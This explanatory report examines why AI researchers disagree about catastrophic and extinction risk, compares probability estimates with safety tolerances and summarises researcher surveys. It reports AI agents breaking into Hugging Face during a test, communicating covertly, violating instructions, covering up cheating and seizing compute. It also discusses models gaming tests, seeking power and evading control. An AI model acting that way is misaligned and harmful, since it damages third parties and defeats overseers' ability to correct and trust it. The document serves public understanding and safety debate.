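# Why AI researchers and developers differ over catastrophic risk, and how a shared baseline could be built

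## What the disagreement is and who takes part in it

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and about what companies and governments should do about that risk. The disagreement is older than today's chatbots, and it exists within companies, university departments and the small field of people who study AI safety full-time. Some people who find extinction far-fetched still worry a great deal about AI for other reasons, so the sides are not simply optimists and pessimists.

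In autumn 2026, public positions were unusually far apart. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). He had spent three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%, The New Indian Express reported. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied that his figure was above 10%, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprinted alongside several similar ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

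Other specialists thought the same scenarios were close to nonsense. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the arguments "sci-fi" in NDTV's *AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity At Risk*. The BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings, and some replied "Lol", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*. Many people held views in between. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace frightening. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quoted a post by his colleague Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, who had begun to ask himself whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure".

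Much of the disagreement is over how specific a prediction of catastrophe has to be. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. He does not think he has to say how, because he expects that an AI able to improve itself without human help would find means nobody has thought of. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a second doctorate in microbiology, calls this "handwaving" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He says that making a pathogen takes more than a design on a screen, because the right steps must be done in the right order at the right temperature. He adds that recipes for chemical weapons are already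 public, yet laws, police and supply chain controls keep the weapons rare. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development, replies that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The system would then not need hands, but the work could still fail, as Xing says it usually does. Xing's evidence is also limited because it comes from human attackers, and he and Soares disagree about whether a much more capable agent would meet the same obstacles.

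The disagreement began long before September 2026. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its modern form. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports that Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and late that month more than 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned for a way to slow development. Coxon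 resigned in September, and days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down.

### The groups

*The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR (McQue, 2026), describes a range of competing voices rather than the two camps usually reported, and this fits the people involved better. Five overlapping groups matter for anyone trying to build common understanding.

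Academic machine-learning researchers study how systems learn from data, mostly in universities, and have no common view of the risk. Xing and Geoffrey Hinton both belong to this group. Hinton won a Nobel prize for work on which modern AI rests, and he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. He called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television, which Ball recounts with some dismay in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) includes his remark that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because whoever has that control will stand between people and their information.

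Researchers at frontier developers build and study the newest models. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out, they work with unreleased systems weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on later ones months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that no one else can see. This early access is a reason to take their alarm seriously, but it also leaves outsiders who doubt them with little to check.

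Engineers who build products on models know in detail how those models fail in use, though they did not train them and cannot look inside them. For example, an engineer at a hospital software company might connect a purchased model to the appointment system and see the errors it makes with real patients' records. Press coverage in September 2026 seldom quoted these engineers.

Safety researchers work mainly on reducing harm from AI, whether at a frontier developer (Hubinger), a nonprofit or a university. They disagree about whether a takeover by AI systems is the main threat, though outsiders tend to assume that they all expect one. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts in the field, found that many did regard takeover as the main threat, but that opposition to this view was stronger than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to show what proportion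 of the field holds each view.

Researchers on fairness and social harm study what AI systems already do to people. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* cites, for example, facial recognition that lets a government track individuals and image generators that produce convincing pictures of events that never happened. Many in this group hold that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from these harms. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this complaint in a keynote that Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes. When a listener objected that everybody already knew about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction, she answered that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" instead. In 2023 Nicolas Miailhe of the Future Society described the split in Mint's *How Worried Should We Be About AI’s Threat to Humanity?* as "the end of the month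 versus the end of the world". His think tank was trying to bring the sides together.

One person can belong to several groups. Heidy Khlaaf, for instance, was a safety engineer at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI. She says that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable and that the extinction claims are not. The groups also compete for money and influence, and Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) called the debate a contest over control and power as much as over AI. That may well be true, but it does not show which technical claims are right.

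### The terms

Most of the disputed scenarios involve either misuse or loss of control. In *misuse*, a person or a state sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal on mutations that would make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The same research could have served vaccine development, which makes such requests hard to judge. In *loss of control*, people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions, and harm can occur without anyone intending it. A small example would be a program that has copied itself to a server its operators do not know about, so that switching off the original would not stop the copy. Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined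 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. It is difficult because an instruction rarely contains everything the person meant. If an engineer tells a coding model to get rid of all the failing tests in a program, the model can follow the literal instruction by deleting the tests instead of fixing the code. Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment describes an extreme case of the same problem, in which an advanced AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories.

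The usual explanation for why a paper clip maker would need the whole Earth is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. In Soares's example, escaped AIs that have no concern for people, and any goal that more computers would serve, will fill the world with computers until humans cannot live in it. The argument assumes that AI systems will hold to a goal over time and pursue it without restraint, and skeptics tend to dispute that assumption. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, told the BBC that there is no real evidence that models will inevitably follow goals that end in human deaths.

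*Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Suppose a model writes 100,000 lines of software overnight. No engineer can read them all by morning, but a second model could pick out the fifty most suspicious lines for an engineer to read. Researchers then need to work out how far to trust the second model.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of mass death or comparable damage, and *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered disease that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity could recover. Discussions often mix the two. When Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines, he was talking about billions of dollars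 of damage, which might not even count as catastrophic, yet newspapers printed the warning in the same articles as the extinction estimates.

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, but people use it for estimates of different things. Ghaffary cites Elon Musk's estimate of up to a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's estimate, at least as the press quotes it, lacks the specific outcome and deadline that Coxon's 10% includes.

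### What a shared baseline is

A *shared baseline* is a set of definitions, facts, measurements and triggers for action that people with different risk estimates all accept. Nobody has to give up or adopt a P(doom) to accept it. Distinguishing agreement on facts, agreement on probabilities and agreement on action helps show what such a baseline can and cannot contain.

People who agree on little else can often agree on facts, meaning what happened or what a test measured. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes from two longtime critics of environmental doom-saying who disclaim any expertise in AI and give little credence to machines with motives of their own. They still accept that the agents in the Hugging Face case communicated covertly, violated instructions and covered up cheating, and a frightened Anthropic employee could accept that description word for word. The 2026 International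 AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, offers another possible point of agreement, that current systems show early signs of some capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. That statement needs a date, because the report appeared in February 2026, before the incidents of that summer.

On probabilities there is no agreement to build on. The same report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

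People who disagree about AI's future can still agree on what to do. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* describes a WIRED panel of specialists in fields from computer security to economics. Their views of AI's future differed, but most thought that safeguards were failing to keep up. Khlaaf, one of the panelists, warned that using current AI models in the operation of nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause nuclear weapons to be used, but that this might change if it became part of the decision-making chain. Khlaaf, the RAND researchers and people who fear superintelligence can all support a rule that keeps AI out of nuclear systems, each for their own reasons, and Khlaaf can do so without assigning any probability to extinction.

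For people who do assign probabilities, simple arithmetic shows how far this can go. A measure is worth its cost *C* when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the measure removes and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. Take invented figures: a loss of $10 trillion, and a testing program that costs $10 million and removes one hundredth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should value the program at $10 billion, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should value it at $100 million. Both should want it, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. Now take a pause in development that costs $200 billion and removes half the risk. At 10% it is worth $500 billion and at 0.1% only $5 billion, so here the two part company. The cheaper the measure, the less the probabilities matter. (The sum assumes that both people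 agree about *r* and *L*, which in practice they may not, and many would refuse to put a price on extinction at all.)

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can also respond to it differently. Coxon and Hubinger give nearly the same probability of extinction over the same decade. Coxon concluded that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, and resigned. Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he stayed. Even if everyone agreed on a probability, much would therefore remain unsettled about what to do.

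This is why the definition includes triggers, which are commitments made in advance. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model that, in a specified test, gives a novice effective help with a dangerous pathogen. A skeptic who expects no model to reach that point gives up little by signing, while a worried researcher who expects it within two years gains a great deal. A measured result is also much closer to the evidence that Xing wants before anyone legislates. Soares objects to all such arrangements because he thinks people could pass the point of no return without noticing, and would have to stop before it. If he is right, a trigger that depends on visible evidence could come too late, so people who differ on the probabilities would still have to agree on how early the tests can give warning.

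## Stating the question so that both sides answer the same one

Yann LeCun and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic roughly agree about the AI systems people use today, but they differ over systems that nobody has built yet. On October 12, 2026, LeCun told a forum in Seoul that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. A month earlier, Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also said in September that present chatbots carry a low risk of extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The year before, posting as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He added that if he had to choose between what one of Anthropic's models would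 want on full reflection and what a median human would, he would probably choose the model.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ran into a similar mismatch. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did without becoming anything like a separate species. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but doesn't think that is the question.

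### Five blanks to fill

A complete statement about AI risk takes the form *"the chance that [system] causes [harm] within [period] is [probability], which is above (or below) [tolerance]."* Speakers usually fill in two or three of these blanks, and listeners tend to fill in the rest with their own assumptions.

The *system* in the question includes how a company builds it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, though he thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Anyone who quotes the 50% without the condition about how developers build AI is applying it to a different system.

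On *harm*, even the report's own term "loss of control" covers very different events. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that significant losses of control are already happening. His example, in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, was the July attack on Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Christiano warned in September of a loss of control that is "catastrophic and irreversible". OpenAI recovered from the July incident, so a person can agree with Russell and still think Christiano is wrong.

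The *period* can change from one interview to the next. In November, Christiano spoke of a severe risk over the next 6 to 12 months (quoted in Zvi 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*) and of a high risk that AI takes control within three years (quoted in Antena 3, *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*). His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, added that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. That third is the chance that a capability exists, and the coin flip has no deadline, so nothing Christiano said supports multiplying the two to get a one-in-six chance of takeover within a year.

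As for *probability*, Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He has also said on CNN that anyone who gives such figures is making a wild guess. His 10% is therefore closer to a judgment that the risk isn't negligible than to a measured rate, such as the failure rate an engineer gets by testing thousands of valves.

Hardly anyone fills in the *tolerance* blank. Christiano wrote in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an "acceptable level" (reported by Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He gave no figure for "acceptable". The table shows the form filled in for five statements from autumn 2026.

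| Speaker | System | Harm | Period | Probability | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | superintelligence that comes from AI improving itself | all humans die | ten years | over 10% | not given |
| Hinton, September | AI smarter than people | all humans die | ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" | not given |
| Christiano, September | AI after a rapid acceleration | irreversible loss of control; most people could die | "very near term" | "meaningful" | "acceptable level", no figure |
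| Christiano, November | AI built as fast as developers can | AI takeover | not given | about 50% | not given |
| LeCun, October | today's AI and its gradual successors | AI takes over the world | not given | in effect zero | safer than building jets |

### Position (a): AI is controllable and will remain so

LeCun is the best-known holder of this view. He told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, in leaky and badly designed test environments. In Seoul he said that a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and rule over people, because AI advances gradually and in many fields. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit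 n'avoir aucune crainte*, he also holds that the drive to dominate is biological and does not come from intelligence.

Of these premises, gradual progress matters most, because engineers can repair a leaky test environment after the first leak only if that leak is small. The premise about biology matters less, because the usual argument for instrumental convergence does not require a drive to dominate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how an evaluation graded them, and that goal was enough to make them break into another company.

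Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion, with more conditions. In their latest statement, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), they separate alignment, which changes the model itself, from *control*, which means safeguards outside the model, such as restrictions on what an agent can reach. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that an extra dollar or hour spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. But they do not consider control a solved problem, and they think people will be able to control more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

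The critic on LessWrong calls it "deeply wrong" to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Christiano made the objection more specific in Toronto. Developers now rely on weaker models to supervise stronger ones and on monitoring the reasoning that models write out, and he said nobody has yet shown that either method works for advanced systems. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that OpenAI had not used the methods that were available, so what happened in July is poor evidence that control fails when somebody tries it. That is a good answer about July, but their cautious optimism about later agents is a forecast.

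They also concede that in 2025 they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. If control works only when companies apply it, then "AI is controllable" is partly a prediction about companies. LeCun's "totally preventable" has the same weakness, because preventable accidents still happen when nobody acts to prevent them.

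### Position (b): present systems are manageable, but the direction of development is not

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Hubinger all worry mainly about where development is heading. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has stated the central premise most directly. In February he told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). His example was hacking, where models had become useful to attackers far faster than anyone had learned to detect and block that use.

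Bengio's language became stronger during the year. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, in The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, though he called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" among the possible outcomes. A week later he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways", and on November 24 CBS News (2026) used his words as a headline, *We're racing towards huge dangers*. Yet his UN speech, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, does not fit the view that it is too late, because he said he was confident that people can build AI that demonstrably stays under their control. He asked for the burden of proof to move to developers, who would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe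 to deploy, under licenses like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

Hubinger's version is specifically about the danger of superintelligence that arises from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. He says Anthropic still lacks an alignment plan for such a system.

Christiano explained the mechanism in his statement of the same week. He expects that if AI research becomes fully automated, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He also thinks that *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give agents an incentive to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they are doing. In his lectures he added that when developers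 penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He said that developers should probably slow down now, which puts him close to position (c), but he joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the company could significantly reduce the risk.

One objection to position (b) comes from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who agrees that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes another to optimists in general, who argue that predictions of disaster from nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug mostly failed because people saw the problem and fixed it. On this view, Bengio's comparison of speeds should also account for alarm making people work faster.

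In his lectures, Christiano partly answers doubts like Marcus's by going through the advantages he thinks AI systems would have over people, including hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. The reply to the historical argument is that AI may leave less time to respond. Programmers knew the date of the Y2K problem years ahead, and Bengio has said that climate change left decades to respond while AI may not. The strength of the historical argument therefore depends largely on how soon AI research becomes fully automated and how fast it then goes. Christiano's forecast for full automation runs from several months to several years, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*. The optimists' examples look fairly encouraging if the answer is several years, but they hardly apply if it is several months. Y2K is also an awkward example for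 anyone who wants less alarm, because alarm was part of why people fixed the problem.

### Position (c): development should already have stopped

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put this view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the institute's most recent statement, in November 2026, their colleague Aaron Scher told TVW that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that building it with current methods and understanding would go "catastrophically wrong". MIRI has called since January 2024 for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit called Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people cannot wait for more signs of increasing capability and need to stop AI now.

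The underlying premise is that developers grow these systems instead of designing them. A company trains a network until it performs well, but no engineer can then inspect it to find out what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the goals specified in training will not remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. If that is right, good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how a much more capable successor would behave, and people might not get a second chance if it behaves badly.

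Scher made a conditional claim about superintelligence built with present methods, and gave no date. LeCun told his audience in Seoul that current AI does not understand the real world well enough and that doing so will require an entirely new kind of system. Someone who believed LeCun could accept Scher's sentence word for word and still not worry, because they would expect present methods never to produce superintelligence. (LeCun himself would reject the sentence.) An argument between LeCun and MIRI about whether superintelligence would be lethal therefore leaves out a large part of their disagreement, which is whether present methods lead to superintelligence.

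Narayanan and Kapoor raise a harder objection, which they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehavior of the summer's agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. That is what one would hope to see if danger rises gradually and people get to practice on small accidents. The other side answers that people only find the agents that hide badly. Christiano adds that the companies' risk assessments would probably not detect a real loss of control until too late. This answer is fair, but a person could give it after any number of harmless incidents. It would be stronger if the people who give it said in advance what record of incidents would change their minds.

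Stopping also has problems. Christiano, who wants a slowdown, worries that the companies' security is too weak to support one. He thinks that if a developer built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that the techniques for building it would leak. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Soares and Yudkowsky can accept both problems, since almost any sacrifice is worth making to avoid what they regard as near-certain death. Their case for stopping therefore depends very heavily on how likely that death is.

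### Position (d): the serious harm is present and social

Researchers on fairness and social harm mostly reject the question that the other three positions answer. They point to the power of a few large companies, society's dependence on infrastructure those companies own, and police use of AI against vulnerable groups. Some regard talk of uncontrollable AI as scientifically unfounded, much as Heidy Khlaaf does. LeCun partly shares this position because he worries about centralized control.

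Tufekci and others who complain about the extinction debate assume that attention to one harm reduces attention to another. Without that assumption, their list of present harms would be a reason to worry about more things, but not to worry less about extinction. Bengio is a counterexample, at least as an individual. He named power concentration to the Security Council as one of three global threats, along with misuse and loss of control, and he had complained in February that such questions get less attention than they deserve. But the critics are talking about newspaper space, research grants and legislators' time, which are limited even if Bengio's concern is not. Somebody could check, grant by grant, whether money for work on extinction comes out of money for work on facial recognition.

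If losses of control are already happening, as Russell's remark suggests, then loss of control is also a present harm, and the contrast between real and speculative harms blurs. People who hold position (d) can reasonably reply that the July incident was a familiar kind of corporate negligence, in which one company ran powerful agents behind inadequate barriers and another company was harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not hold this position, also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives companies a reason to control their agents, but they still need to know how. People who hold position (d) have no special reason to disagree with Hinton or with LeCun on that narrower question.

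### Three meanings of "limit"

"AI is past safe limits" is ambiguous in a way the five blanks do not fully capture. Suppose a 50-tonne truck crosses a bridge with a posted limit of 40 tonnes, and the bridge holds. The driver says that nothing happened, the highway engineer says that the truck was over the limit, and both are right. A third person might ask whether the chance of collapse was greater than the public should bear, and would need to know how much safety margin the designers had built in.

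In the driver's sense, a limit is *harm that has occurred*. AI has not caused mass death, so it has not passed a limit of that size. It has passed smaller ones, since Hugging Face suffered a real break-in. Where to set the line is a choice, and Bengio said in September that even a shutdown of the banking system would be "very, very serious".

The posted 40 tonnes corresponds to *a capability that has been reached*. Here the test is what a system can do, whether or not it has done any damage. Bengio used this sense when he told Canada's House of Commons in March that nobody should deploy models that could evade human control, and added that such models were "on the horizon". In September a UN scientific panel defined loss of control in similarly practical terms, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" leaves room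 for dispute. LeCun would say that OpenAI could have constrained its agents in July and simply failed to, while Russell counts the failure itself. (Developers' own thresholds are also mostly limits of this kind.)

Christiano's "acceptable level" matches the question of the third person at the bridge, who asks about *a risk above what society tolerates*. We can have passed such a limit before any harm is done or any particular capability is reached, because a forecast alone can put the risk above it. MIRI takes this kind of position. When Krueger says "stop now" and a skeptic answers that nothing terrible has happened, the skeptic is answering a claim about tolerance with the driver's sense of the word.

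### One estimate against several tolerances

Suppose that someone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 2% in ten years. The figure is only an example, and well below Hubinger's. Regulators usually state limits per year, so the first step is to convert it. If the yearly chance *q* stays constant, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, and this has to equal 0.98. Hence

*q* = 1 − 0.98^(1/10) ≈ 0.00202,

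which is about 0.2% a year, or one in 495. Over five years it comes to 1.0%. The constant rate is a convenience. Hubinger and Christiano expect the danger to arrive with self-improving AI, so on their picture most of the 2% might fall within a single year, and the risk in that year would be nearly ten times the average.

The threshold most favorable to AI comes from the Australian publication IDM. In its report on a June 2026 MIT study that asked experts about catastrophes by 2030, IDM added that many risk-governance frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Our 1.0% is a tenth of that. The threshold is equivalent to 19% over a decade, so even a 10% chance over ten years, close to the figures Hubinger and Hinton gave, would pass, at only 5.1% over five years. That such a large risk passes is a reason to doubt the comparison. The experts in the study counted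 as a catastrophe anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a bad hurricane can cause), or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilization. A tolerance for events of that size is a very poor guide to what risk of extinction is tolerable. IDM also named none of the frameworks, and a risk that falls short of intolerable is not necessarily acceptable.

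Nuclear safety standards are stricter. In its guidance on nuclear power stations, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set one in 10,000 per year as the highest risk of death that a member of the public should have to bear from any large industrial plant. If AI kills everyone, each person's chance of dying that way equals the chance of the event, one in 495 a year, which is about twenty times the British limit.

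How the AI estimate compares with American nuclear safety goals depends on whether it is set against one reactor or all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works with goals of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000. Against a single reactor, the AI estimate is 20 times the first goal and 200 times the second. But the estimate covers all the AI in the world, so an optimist could fairly compare it with all the world's reactors. If about 400 reactors each just met the American goals, there would be core damage somewhere every 25 years and a large release every 250, both more frequent than the AI estimate of one in 495. A pessimist would reply that core damage is far less serious than the end of humanity (the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 partly melted a core and killed nobody directly), and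 that regulators already demand ten times more safety for the worse of the two accidents.

Aviation safety targets offer one way to interpret LeCun's "safer than jets" remark. American and European certification guidance starts from a target of no more than one catastrophic accident caused by system failures per ten million flight hours. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, this comes to three in 10,000 a year, or about 0.3% over ten years. The 2% estimate is nearly seven times as high. Taken literally, LeCun's remark commits him to a risk below about 0.3% in that period, even before allowing for the difference between one airliner and the whole of humanity. He may not have meant anything so exact, but his critics can ask him about that number.

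Suppose two engineers agree about everything technical, including the 2% estimate. One compares it with the 10%-in-five-years mark and calls AI safe, while the other compares it with the risk to people living near a reactor and calls AI unsafe. More research on language models would not help them, because they disagree about what to compare the estimate with. The first might add that AI will cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, and a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction amounts to some 16 million expected deaths a year, so by that count AI would have to prevent a little over a quarter of all deaths to offset the risk. The second can answer that extinction would also end every later generation, and that nobody has asked the public whether it wants to accept the risk.

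## Measuring how concern is spread

People who resign in public or give interviews about extinction have chosen to speak, so their statements cannot show how common their views are. Measuring that requires asking many researchers the same question, including those who would never have raised the subject. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times since 2016. Its staff write to everyone they can reach who recently published at leading AI venues (two conferences in 2022, five conferences and a journal since 2023), and they keep the questions almost unchanged between rounds.

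AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, the month Coxon left Anthropic, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and the release of the past two years' models. Later polls are much smaller, such as Cybernews's October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, which Playtech covered in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

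AI Impacts asks about danger and timing. It uses *high-level machine intelligence* to mean the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column of the table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of reaching that point.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Question about the worst outcomes | Median | Mean | High-level machine intelligence |
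|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | not given | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | chance that AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | not given | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | same as 2022 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | same as 2022 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

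Since 2022, the wording has concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" caused by future AI advances, with no deadline. The medians up to 2023 come from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the method. The 2023 mean, from the 1,321 people asked this version of the question, appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the fullest account of the latest round, and the Czech site SMARTmania reports the same median and mean in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. There are two dates for 2022 because Portfolio gives 2059, while Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues imply 2060 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2023 round.

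Researchers' answers vary widely around the median of 10%. Across all three versions of the extinction question in the latest round, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The figure is right, since the middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 25%. But about three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, which they would not have done if they thought the whole idea was science fiction.

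Most respondents are also hopeful. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, so about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw a serious risk. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

A high estimate of the risk also doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, though the share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. Since 51% put the risk at 10% or more, at least 17% of respondents must have done so without preferring a slower pace, if the same people answered both questions.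 They may doubt that slowing would help or think the benefits are worth the risk, and these two groups would respond to quite different arguments.

### What moved after ChatGPT

Researchers brought their forecasts forward more between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, than between any other consecutive rounds. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts also asks about the *full automation of labor*, when machines could take over every occupation, and that date moved from 2164 to 2116.

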